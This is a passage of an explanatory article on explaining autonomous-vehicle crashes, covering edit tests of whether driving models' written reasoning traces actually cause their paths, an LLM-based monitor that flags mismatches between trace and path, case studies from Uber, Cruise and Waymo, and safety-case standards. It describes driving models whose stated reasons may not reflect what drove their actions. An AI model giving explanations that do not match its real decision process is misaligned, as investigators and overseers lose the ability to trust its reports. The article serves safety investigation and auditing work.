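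Gao and colleagues argue that the link between reason and motion holds "by construction". That is true of the rule-based planner but not of the model trained to copy it. The copy learned to produce both the text and the path, but nothing in its training forces it to use the text to produce the path. An edit test like KAIST's could show whether it does. If so, changing the distance to the red light in the text to 40 m should make the copy brake later.

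A more direct way to make the text affect the driving is to compute the car's path from it. Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and acceleration from each model's text and used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn them into a path. This raised driving scores for eight of the ten models but lowered them for Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. A trace from such a system reliably shows which manoeuvre the text specified, but not why, because "brake for the pedestrian" and "brake for the van" would produce the same path.

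*Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that most fixes use training to encourage consistency between a model's stated reasons and its actions, while guarantees come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. After a crash, a record from software that chose or vetoed the car's path is better evidence than an explanation from a well-trained model.

These experiments used research driving models, so their results may not apply to commercial fleets. Gao and colleagues state that driverless fleets already in service use rule-based planners whose decisions engineers can inspect. Waymo, however, says that a learned component generates its cars' paths. We can't tell from either description whether a written reason would be faithful, so an investigator who receives reasoning traces from an operator should ask for the results of an edit test on the software version that was driving.

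### An unfaithful trace can still be a warning

A mismatch between the text and the path can reveal a problem, even if the text never influenced the path. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. They judged a third of the traces unusable, mostly because these described things the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Among the 100 sound traces, the path contradicted the text in 26 cases. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3%).

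The researchers then built an automatic monitor that gives a language model the text, the path and the car's position relative to its lane. The best version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A monitor based on the two-second following rule caught four and raised 33 false alarms. With only nine unsafe paths, these rates are uncertain. The test also excluded the unsound traces, which nobody would filter out while the car was driving.

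In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths, five were consistent with their text. A consistency monitor should not be expected to catch such cases. In the invented crash, it would raise no alert as the car drove towards the pedestrian, since "hold speed because a car is close behind" matches a path that holds speed.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the text or the path is wrong. When the two disagreed, the text usually described the better manoeuvre for eight of the ten models that Wagner and colleagues tested, but the path was better more often for Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. A car should therefore respond cautiously to an alarm, for example by handing over to a simpler safety system, rather than switching to the manoeuvre in the text.

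Wagner and colleagues take their results to mean that traces are more trustworthy for auditing than people assume. That conclusion is reasonable if the auditor wants to know whether the model could work out a sensible plan, but it doesn't help explain a crash, because a good plan that the car ignored is not the reason for what it did.

### A test to run before logging traces as evidence

An engineer can combine these methods into a fairly short acceptance test. The test should use the exact software version that will be on the road and scenes in which other road users affect the car. The engineer should set the pass marks before seeing the results.

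1. **Check the equipment.** Run each scene several times without changes to measure how much the path varies. Insert the model's own text and confirm that the path stays within that range. Then confirm that inserted text reaches the part of the software that generates the path, since otherwise a result of "no effect" means nothing.
2. **Change the stated manoeuvre.** Replace "hold speed" with "brake hard", subtract the effect of a paraphrase, and check that the path changes in the right direction. Report the distance and the share of scenes that passed, because an average can hide many failures.
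3. **Change only the reason.** Keep the manoeuvre and name a different cause. For the invented crash, the engineer could change the distance to the car behind from 10 m to 40 m. If braking starts no earlier, the path probably does not depend on that part of the text.
4. **Remove the named road user from the sensor data.** Both the reason and the path should change. If only the text changes, the model is describing the scene without explaining its driving.
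5. **Remove road users that the text leaves out.** If the trace mentions only the pedestrian, but deleting the car behind brings the braking forward from 1.3 s to 0.5 s, the trace has omitted a cause.
6. **Compare the text with the path, measured relative to the lane.** This catches contradictions, but a pass here cannot make up for a failure in any of the earlier steps.

The engineer should repeat the test after every software update and store the results with the version number. After a crash, an investigator should also run steps 2 to 5 on the crash scene, because a model that passes in 95% of scenes may have crashed in one of the other 5%. If the model fails, the manufacturer can keep the text as a possible warning signal, but should label it "generated description" in the log, not "reason for decision".

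## How real crashes and violations have been explained

Investigators of real crashes have relied on logs, video and interviews far more than on removal tests. When anyone reran the software, it was usually the manufacturer. Five well-documented cases from 2018 to 2026 show how much these methods can explain. The same questions apply to each: what the car perceived, what it expected other people to do, what it decided, which counterfactuals were tested, who saw the evidence, and whether the repair worked.

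### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system, with a safety driver in the seat. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

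The car's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. According to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away. The software first labelled her a vehicle, changed the label several times, and never predicted she would cross the car's lane.

*Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, explains that the system reset its tracking each time it changed its label for Herzberg. Predicting where someone is going depends on knowing where they have just been, so each reset lost the evidence that she was moving towards the car's path. The designers had also not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

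| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | Changed the label repeatedly and forecast no crossing |
| 1.5 s | Planned to steer around her as a stationary object partly in the lane |
| 1.2 s | Recognised a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the swerve |
| 0.2 s | Alerted the safety driver that it was starting a gradual slowdown |

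Three seconds before impact, a log entry of "hold speed: object not entering lane" might have accurately recorded the software's decision, even though the software was wrong about the object.

The wrong forecast only partly explains the crash, because the system still had 1.2 s after it recognised the emergency, a figure that the news site Smart Cities Dive also reports. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because both functions behaved erratically. The car was travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and had about 21 m left. Immediate full braking at 7 m/s², the same rate as the invented car, would have cut the impact speed to about 10 mph. This rough calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up pressure, but it suggests that the forecasting fault caused the crash and that disabling emergency braking made it much worse.

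Uber ran its own counterfactual test and told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). A car travelling at 40 mph, four seconds from impact, can stop in time by braking at only 2.2 m/s².

The result shows that the crash was preventable, but not which change would have prevented it, because Uber had altered the system extensively and its statement covered all the alterations together. To find out, an engineer would have to restore the old software and test each repair separately: keeping the tracking history when an object's label changes, allowing for people crossing mid-block, and enabling the brakes. Any repair that prevented the crash on its own would point to a necessary cause, and there could be more than one.

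The NTSB could examine more than Uber's summary. Its investigators wrote a separate 16-page *Vehicle Automation Report* on the driving system and also examined the company. The safety driver had been watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test-car crews from two people to one, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

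The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak state oversight as contributing factors. The tracking resets do not appear in the statement of probable cause.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with her pinned underneath. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) comments that a human driver would probably have stayed put.

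The impact and the dragging need different explanations. Removing the human driver from the scene would have prevented both, so a removal test would correctly identify that driver as a cause of the dragging. But the test would not reveal the only fault Cruise could repair, which was how its car behaved after hitting someone.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find that fault and published its report in January 2024. Exponent concluded that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over out of the traffic, which was its programmed response to a side impact and would have been a sensible one. One of its cameras still had the pedestrian's lower legs in view, but the software did not detect that she was under the car.

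Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 so that a car would stay where it was after this kind of collision. The company said that with the new software, its car would have remained stationary on 2 October. This is a better test of the explanation than Uber's, because the repair addressed one response and Cruise predicted a specific difference. But Cruise ran the test itself, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, before there was much evidence of how the repair performed on the road.

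The technical cause was fairly easy to establish. What regulators learned about the event, and when, became a much larger problem for the company.

Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash and played them video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its conduct, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened instead of explaining it themselves. Poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

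Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. According to Bloomberg, California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful, and the injured woman received a settlement of about $10 million.

Cruise's first account failed because it ended too early. Much of it was accurate, since another driver hit the pedestrian first and the robotaxi braked. Anyone who has to accept an explanation of a crash should check that it continues until the car has made its final stop and the injured person is free. Some of the Molly questions about the minutes after a collision would require this.

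Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both worked for Cruise, which is normally a reason for caution. But their main findings damaged the company, so those findings are more credible than ones that cleared it would have been.

### Recalls over wrong forecasts

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and was angled across two lanes. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and tow truck pointed in different directions. Waymo had already updated its fleet when it recalled the software in 444 vehicles in February 2024.

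The second car met nearly the same scene with the same software and failed in the same way, so a temporary sensor fault is an unlikely explanation. To show that the forecast caused the collisions, an engineer would still have to rerun the scene with the correct forecast inserted and check that the car went around the truck. Waymo said that it had tested and validated its fix, but its public account did not include results from such a rerun.

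Waymo's school bus recall included a fuller explanation of the cause. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, Waymo attributes this to two pieces of software that worked badly together.

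The older piece keeps Waymo cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The newer piece changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. It arrived in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

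According to Waymo, neither piece alone was enough to produce this behaviour. The older feature had existed for some time without producing it, and an error about whether the car was blocking the bus would have been harmless if the software had not acted on it. Each piece was a necessary set, in the terms used for the invented crash.

Waymo changed its software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The filing does not state that the company also corrected the forecasts. If Waymo did not, the software may still have wrongly classified the car at times as blocking a bus, even though this no longer made the car move when it should have stayed stopped. That would matter if the same error could affect the car's behavior in other situations.

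According to the filing, Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, decided on an urgent software change on 30 October, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty and explained the cause under the description of the defect instead. It did not explain why the new prediction method led the software to treat the car as obstructing someone, which an engineer elsewhere would need to know to avoid the same mistake.

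When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had likely happened earlier. Any before the August release would need another explanation.

### The forecasts NHTSA asked to see

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside synchronised renderings of the paths the car planned, the paths it predicted for relevant road users, and everyone's speed. It also asked for a brief explanation of each decision that led to a collision or a possible traffic violation. If the video did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of whatever else in perception or planning influenced the decision.

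In its request, NHTSA defined the system to include software and data "on or off the vehicle" and asked for all video of any remote assistance. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the figure needed to calculate a violation rate from the number of violations.

An investigator could use these materials to answer most questions about what the car predicted. But as with a logged reason, a forecast shown beside a plan may not have produced that plan. In its letter, the agency demands any analyses and simulations that Waymo has carried out or planned, but it does not specifically request a rerun with the forecast corrected, which it could have done in one sentence.

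### After the school bus repair

School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* describes cars still illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, after several attempts to correct the problem. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop running its cars while pupils were travelling. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

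One incident after the repair had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what followed:

1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
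3. Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo.
4. The agent answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed.

The car had stopped correctly and sent the agent the right question, but it received a wrong answer. Explaining why it then moved does not require the error about blocking the bus, which the recall addressed. The car would probably have stayed where it was if the agent had answered "Yes", but the NTSB has not reported testing this. Nor has it explained why the software needed to send a query about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, what the agent could see, or whether the cars driving past influenced the answer. Its investigation is still open.

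Saying only that the remote agent made a mistake would be true but of little use to an engineer. The software let a single human answer override whatever had made the car stop. Waymo could retrain the agent, show agents better images, or have the car stay put when its sensor data conflicts with the answer. An investigator would need to rerun the incident with each change separately to find out which one would have kept the car in place.

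The best independent evidence came from several external cameras on the bus, including some that film drivers who ignore the stop arm. Without them, a school district would have had to rely on witnesses or on Waymo. Accounts differ even on the basic layout. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes the Waymo as stopping behind the bus, but the NTSB, working from video, describes it as approaching from the opposite direction. A simulation based on the news story would therefore start with the car on the wrong side of the road.

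On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency wants to know whether the recall repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating its cars.

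The timing alone cannot show that the repair failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year then passed before the new query. Even if violations had become several times rarer, most of them could still fall in the longer period. Investigators would need to compare the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the repair, and to sort the later incidents by cause. The repair may have ended the behaviour it targeted while the cars went on passing buses for other reasons, such as the one behind the 12 January incident.

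Outsiders can't do this calculation because NHTSA's filing marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, which nobody has publicly reconciled with the district's 19 incidents. Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. But a car is cited only if someone catches it and issues a ticket, and those months include the summer holidays. The query is a set of questions, and NHTSA has not found that the repair failed.

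### Santa Monica and the model human driver

Within days of a Waymo car hitting a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company published *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Waymo said that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

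The 14 mph figure came from NIEON, a computer model whose name is short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and two colleagues, all of whom worked for Waymo, describe an always-attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population". The model takes over when a collision threatens, and works in three steps.

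The response-time model treats a driver's reaction as a change of belief. The driver starts with one expectation, such as a clear lane, and gives it up as surprising evidence builds up. Analysts mark when the surprising event begins and when it becomes unmistakable. A statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving then uses the time between those points to produce a single estimate of when a person would respond.

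The simulated driver then brakes, and deceleration increases at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The simulator also tries braking while swerving to each side, within limits taken from human near-crashes. It rejects swerves that would leave the road or hit something beside the car.

The simulator records whether the model driver hits the other person and at what speed. In an earlier test on 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the model driver avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model driver reduced it by 84%.

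A small difference in response time has a large effect on impact speed. If both drivers brake equally hard, the difference between an impact at 14 mph and one at 6 mph is about 1.9 m of braking distance, which a car doing 17 mph covers in a quarter of a second. So the Santa Monica comparison depends on an estimate of human response time accurate to well within a quarter of a second. Because the model uses one estimate instead of a range, it doesn't show how much the 14 mph figure might vary between attentive people.

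Waymo has published the method, but checking the 14 mph figure would require the video, the car's log and the point at which analysts judged that the child became visible. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, called on Waymo to share the video. Federal investigators have some of this material. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on footage from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. It confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact and does not mention the model.

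### Why the comparison does not explain the crash

The model driver does what the real car did, at the same speed, until the danger appears. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to measure emergency reactions separately from *conflict avoidance*, meaning precautions such as slowing down where parked vehicles block the view. This is sensible for that purpose, but it means that in Santa Monica the model driver was also travelling at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school.

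In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this, arguing that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child was visible, because a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. The NTSB's account gives his argument some support. The nine-year-old had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She crossed between that car and a large SUV in front of it, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The limit where the self-driving car hit her was 25 mph, so its speed was legal.

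Waymo's own figures allow a rough check. Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount. In Santa Monica, the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car doing 15 mph would have stopped just short of the child with the same braking from the same point. At 16 mph, it would have hit her at less than 2 mph.

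Both of Waymo's speeds are approximate, so this calculation can't establish what would have happened. But it shows that a precaution as small as keeping to the previous speed limit for another 40 feet might have mattered as much as the car's quick reactions. A comparison that starts both drivers at the same speed can't show this.

Comparing the car with a model driver also cannot reveal a fault in the software. In the invented crash, the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian at 9.1 m/s because its planner waits an extra 0.8 s. A model driver with the same brakes and a 1.5 s response time would cover 18 m before braking, have 2 m left, and hit the pedestrian at √(12² − 2 × 7 × 2), or 10.8 m/s. The manufacturer could truthfully announce that its car had outperformed an attentive human, although there would have been no collision without the 0.8 s rule. The invented car with the slow detector would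 also outperform the model driver.

It is still worth asking whether a person would have done better. A regulator deciding whether to allow a fleet on the road needs a standard of acceptable driving, and a consistent model of a human driver is a fairer standard than whichever driver happened to be in an old crash. But this comparison replaces the software's response with a human one and measures the change in outcome, which doesn't explain why the car acted as it did. An engineer looking for that explanation has to keep the software the same and change its inputs.

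Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers can also set a low standard. On 12 January in Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus as the Waymo. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. Those rates help show how the danger compares with that from human drivers, but they don't explain why the software moved off.

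Waymo has since introduced a successor called the Reference Driver, or ReD. According to Waymo (2026), the model updates its estimates as a scene develops, allows for uncertainty about other people's intentions and selects its own manoeuvre. It can also represent a driver who slows down before a conflict begins, which would answer part of Koopman's objection. It runs without human annotators, and Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can test the method.

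They should be cautious about applying it to Santa Monica. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), which presents the underlying research, tested the model on three situations: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that drifts across, and a car that fails to yield at an intersection. None involves a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) notes that the 14 mph figure came from the older model.

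NHTSA's question is closer to Koopman's. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave there. Investigators would have to find out whether the planner allowed for a hidden child, and what speed it would have chosen if it had given that possibility more weight. The NTSB's published account is still preliminary, and NHTSA has not announced a finding.

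### Which questions each investigation answered

| Question | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco | Waymo, towed truck | Waymo, school buses | Waymo, Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the car perceive? | A person, under changing labels | A side impact that had not happened | A pickup at an odd angle to its tow truck | Open for the incidents after the repair | The child as she emerged, by Waymo's account |
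| What did it expect others to do? | Not to cross its lane | Not the main issue in the dragging | To move along the wrong path | To need the space it was occupying, before the repair | Not published |
| Why did it act as it did? | No forecast of a crossing, then no emergency braking | Programmed to pull over after a side impact | Acted on the wrong forecast | Put clearing the way first; later causes open | Open, including its choice of speed |
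| Which counterfactual did anyone test? | Revised software, by Uber | Revised software, by Cruise | None published | None published | A model human driver, by Waymo |
| Who saw the evidence? | NTSB, which published technical details | Cruise's consultants; regulators saw some of it late | Mainly Waymo | Waymo and federal investigators; school district has bus video | Waymo and federal investigators |
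| Did the repair work? | Yes, according to Uber | Yes, according to Cruise | Yes, according to Waymo | Under investigation | No finding yet |

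## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

After a company explains a crash and repairs its software, it still has to show in its safety case that its cars are safe enough to keep driving. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. An explanation of a crash can support or disprove a claim in that argument, but only if someone has checked that the explanation is true.

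### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on city streets". Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a simulation. The reasoning that connects the evidence to the broad claim, called the argument, has to show why the narrower claims together establish the broad one.

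Many engineers draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for goals, strategies, context and evidence. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, drew one for SimLingo, a research driving model that follows instructions from its user. The top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. According to the context notes, the model drives in a simulator and relies on a camera, and the vehicles and pedestrians around it behave randomly. Narrower goals cover rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones in situations such as overtaking or reversing.

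The context of a test matters as much as the goals. People on a real street respond to the car, so a test among traffic that moves randomly would be weak evidence for a claim about how the car merges or yields.

A GSN diagram can help readers notice claims that have no supporting evidence. But *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. For example, the invented car with the slow detector logged a false reason for its late braking, and that log entry could still appear in the diagram as evidence.

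### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the design was not good enough for the situation. The invented crash falls mainly under ISO 21448 because the planner delayed braking as its designers had intended.

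ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it applies to the AI system and its models, and engineers use it together with the two older standards. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, combines reusable argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, describes six stages that result in 34 pieces of evidence.

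UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle and its operation, and the other standards can fit inside it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) pairs UL 4600 with ISO 5083, another standard for automated driving.

These documents rarely use the word "explanation" for the evidence they require. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), who all work for Nvidia, searched AMLAS and the three ISO documents for clauses that require explanatory evidence, explicitly or by implication. The table combines their reading with what UL 4600 calls for, and adds an example from the invented crash.

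| Use of an explanation | What the standards ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | ISO 26262: an analysis of hazards and their risks. ISO 21448: the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800: the chain from trigger to error | A car close behind leads to a forecast of a rear-end collision, which delays braking |
| Checking a model | ISO 21448: analysis of whether decisions rest on relevant data. AMLAS: evidence that the model meets its safety requirements | Removal tests show whether the plan depends on the pedestrian |
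| Monitoring in use | AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800: signals that reveal anomalies. UL 4600: safety measures with thresholds | A count of the times a following car delayed braking |
| Revising the case after an incident | ISO 21448: whether the trigger was known. ISO/PAS 8800: the root cause and an updated argument. UL 4600: correction of any claim that proves false | The crash disproves a claim about prompt braking |

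ISO/PAS 8800 describes most precisely how an AI error arises and spreads. A triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the AI component, the component makes an error, and the error can spread through the rest of the system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that weaknesses discovered on the road should feed back into the component's safety requirements, so a good crash explanation can inform those requirements.

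The same standard assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out. An explanation may establish that a detector took 1.2 s to recognise a pedestrian, but without a target nobody can tell whether that breaks a requirement. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) also finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models in vehicles, which include the models that write reasoning traces.

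UL 4600 has the clearest mechanism for revising a safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct its argument. The rate at which a camera misses pedestrians, say 1%, is not an SPI by itself, because the acceptable rate depends on what the car's other sensors catch.

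In an example close to the invented crash, ULSE, which publishes UL 4600, says a safety case should cover what happens if a pedestrian enters the road unexpectedly, including how prediction and braking respond, which timing assumptions the developers made and what risk remains. The planner's extra 0.8 s is one of those timing assumptions, so a company that covered this case properly would have had to disclose it to its assessor before the crash. ULSE also describes an American bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require a safety case for automated trucks in interstate commerce.

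Explanations matter even when a car passes its tests. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) note that a car may avoid hitting a pedestrian only because its randomised planner happened to pick a path around them. They also describe hypothetical software that uses shirt colour to predict who will step into the road, having learned this from accidental patterns in its training data. Human testers would be unlikely to vary shirt colour, and might misread the cause of a failure, because they would not expect colour to matter.

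### Why a ranked list is not a chain of causes

SHAP is the explanation method that appears most often in research on self-driving cars, according to a survey of 84 papers that Priyadershi and colleagues cite. It calculates a Shapley value for each of a model's inputs, which is how much adding that input changes the prediction, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. The result is a list of inputs ranked by importance.

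The invented crash has few enough inputs to do this by hand. The prediction is the impact speed, and the starting scene contains the pedestrian and the van but neither of the other cars. Adding only the car behind or only the car alongside causes no collision, but adding both causes an impact at 9.1 m/s. Whichever car is added second therefore gets credit for the full 9.1 m/s, and averaging the two orders gives each car about 4.5 m/s.

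The numbers in the list are correct, but they do not show that one car delayed the braking and the other ruled out a swerve. An engineer with only the list would not know to look for the 0.8 s rule.

A ranking can also put an effect above its cause. Suppose an analyst trains a model on crash logs to predict impact speed, and the inputs include both the braking delay and whether a car was close behind. The model can predict well from the delay alone. SHAP may then give the car behind a score near zero, even though that car caused the delay.

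Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP at association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels, which is fair for a model trained on logs. In the two-car calculation, though, each number came from rerunning the scene with a car added, which is an intervention. SHAP values calculated from reruns can therefore be causal, but the output is still a list that does not show how its items are linked.

### The Nvidia rubric

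Priyadershi and colleagues turned the requirements they found into 19 criteria and asked which kinds of explanation could meet them. The criteria cover seven stages in the life of a driving system. For identifying hazards, an explanation needs to contain:

- a directed chain from cause to effect
- a measured size for the effect
- control for common causes, which can make two unrelated things appear linked
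- a list of triggering conditions

To help investigate an incident, an explanation must locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, classify the trigger as known or unknown, and support an update to the safety case. The three criteria for managing data are whether the training data is complete, whether it is representative, and whether engineers can trace known weaknesses to requirements for the data. For monitoring, an explanation must provide a signal that the car can compute while driving, that reveals anomalies, and that keeps a safety indicator up to date. Another five criteria cover safety requirements (two), model development (one) and verification (two).

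The researchers scored six methods on each criterion. A method "satisfies" a criterion if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, "partly satisfies" it if the output implies this without guaranteeing it, and "fails" it if the output cannot contain it. A structural causal model satisfies the criterion for a directed chain because it consists of variables joined by arrows. A counterfactual partly satisfies this criterion because it shows one path at a time, and SHAP fails it.

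| Method | Output | Satisfies | Partly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Variables joined by cause and effect | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | The route by which a change takes effect | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | A changed input that would alter the result | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of inputs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | An action, its target and a stated reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
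| GradCAM | A heatmap over the camera image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare methods at each stage, the researchers gave 2 points for satisfying a criterion, 1 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing. They then took the best score from the two causal methods, which are the top two in the table, and subtracted the best score from the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

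Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8 points. The structural causal model scored 8, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scored 3. The gap is (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap is at least 30%.

| Stage | Criteria | Best causal against best non-causal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 8 against 3 | 62.5% |
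| Safety requirements | 2 | Equal | 0 |
| Data management | 3 | 6 against 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | Reasoning trace ahead | Below 0 |
| Verification | 2 | Equal | 0 |
| Monitoring in use | 3 | 4 against 4 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 8 against 4 | 50% |

The 50-point gap at incident investigation matters most for explaining a crash. A heatmap or a ranked list may help an investigator decide where to look, but neither can separate a root cause from a symptom. The result does not depend much on the threshold, because the same three stages qualify at any value up to 50%. At 30%, they still qualify if any single score drops by one step. Yet the two surveys that Priyadershi and colleagues examined report no use of either causal method at any stage.

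### How far to trust the rubric

So far, only the researchers have scored the methods. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original results, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

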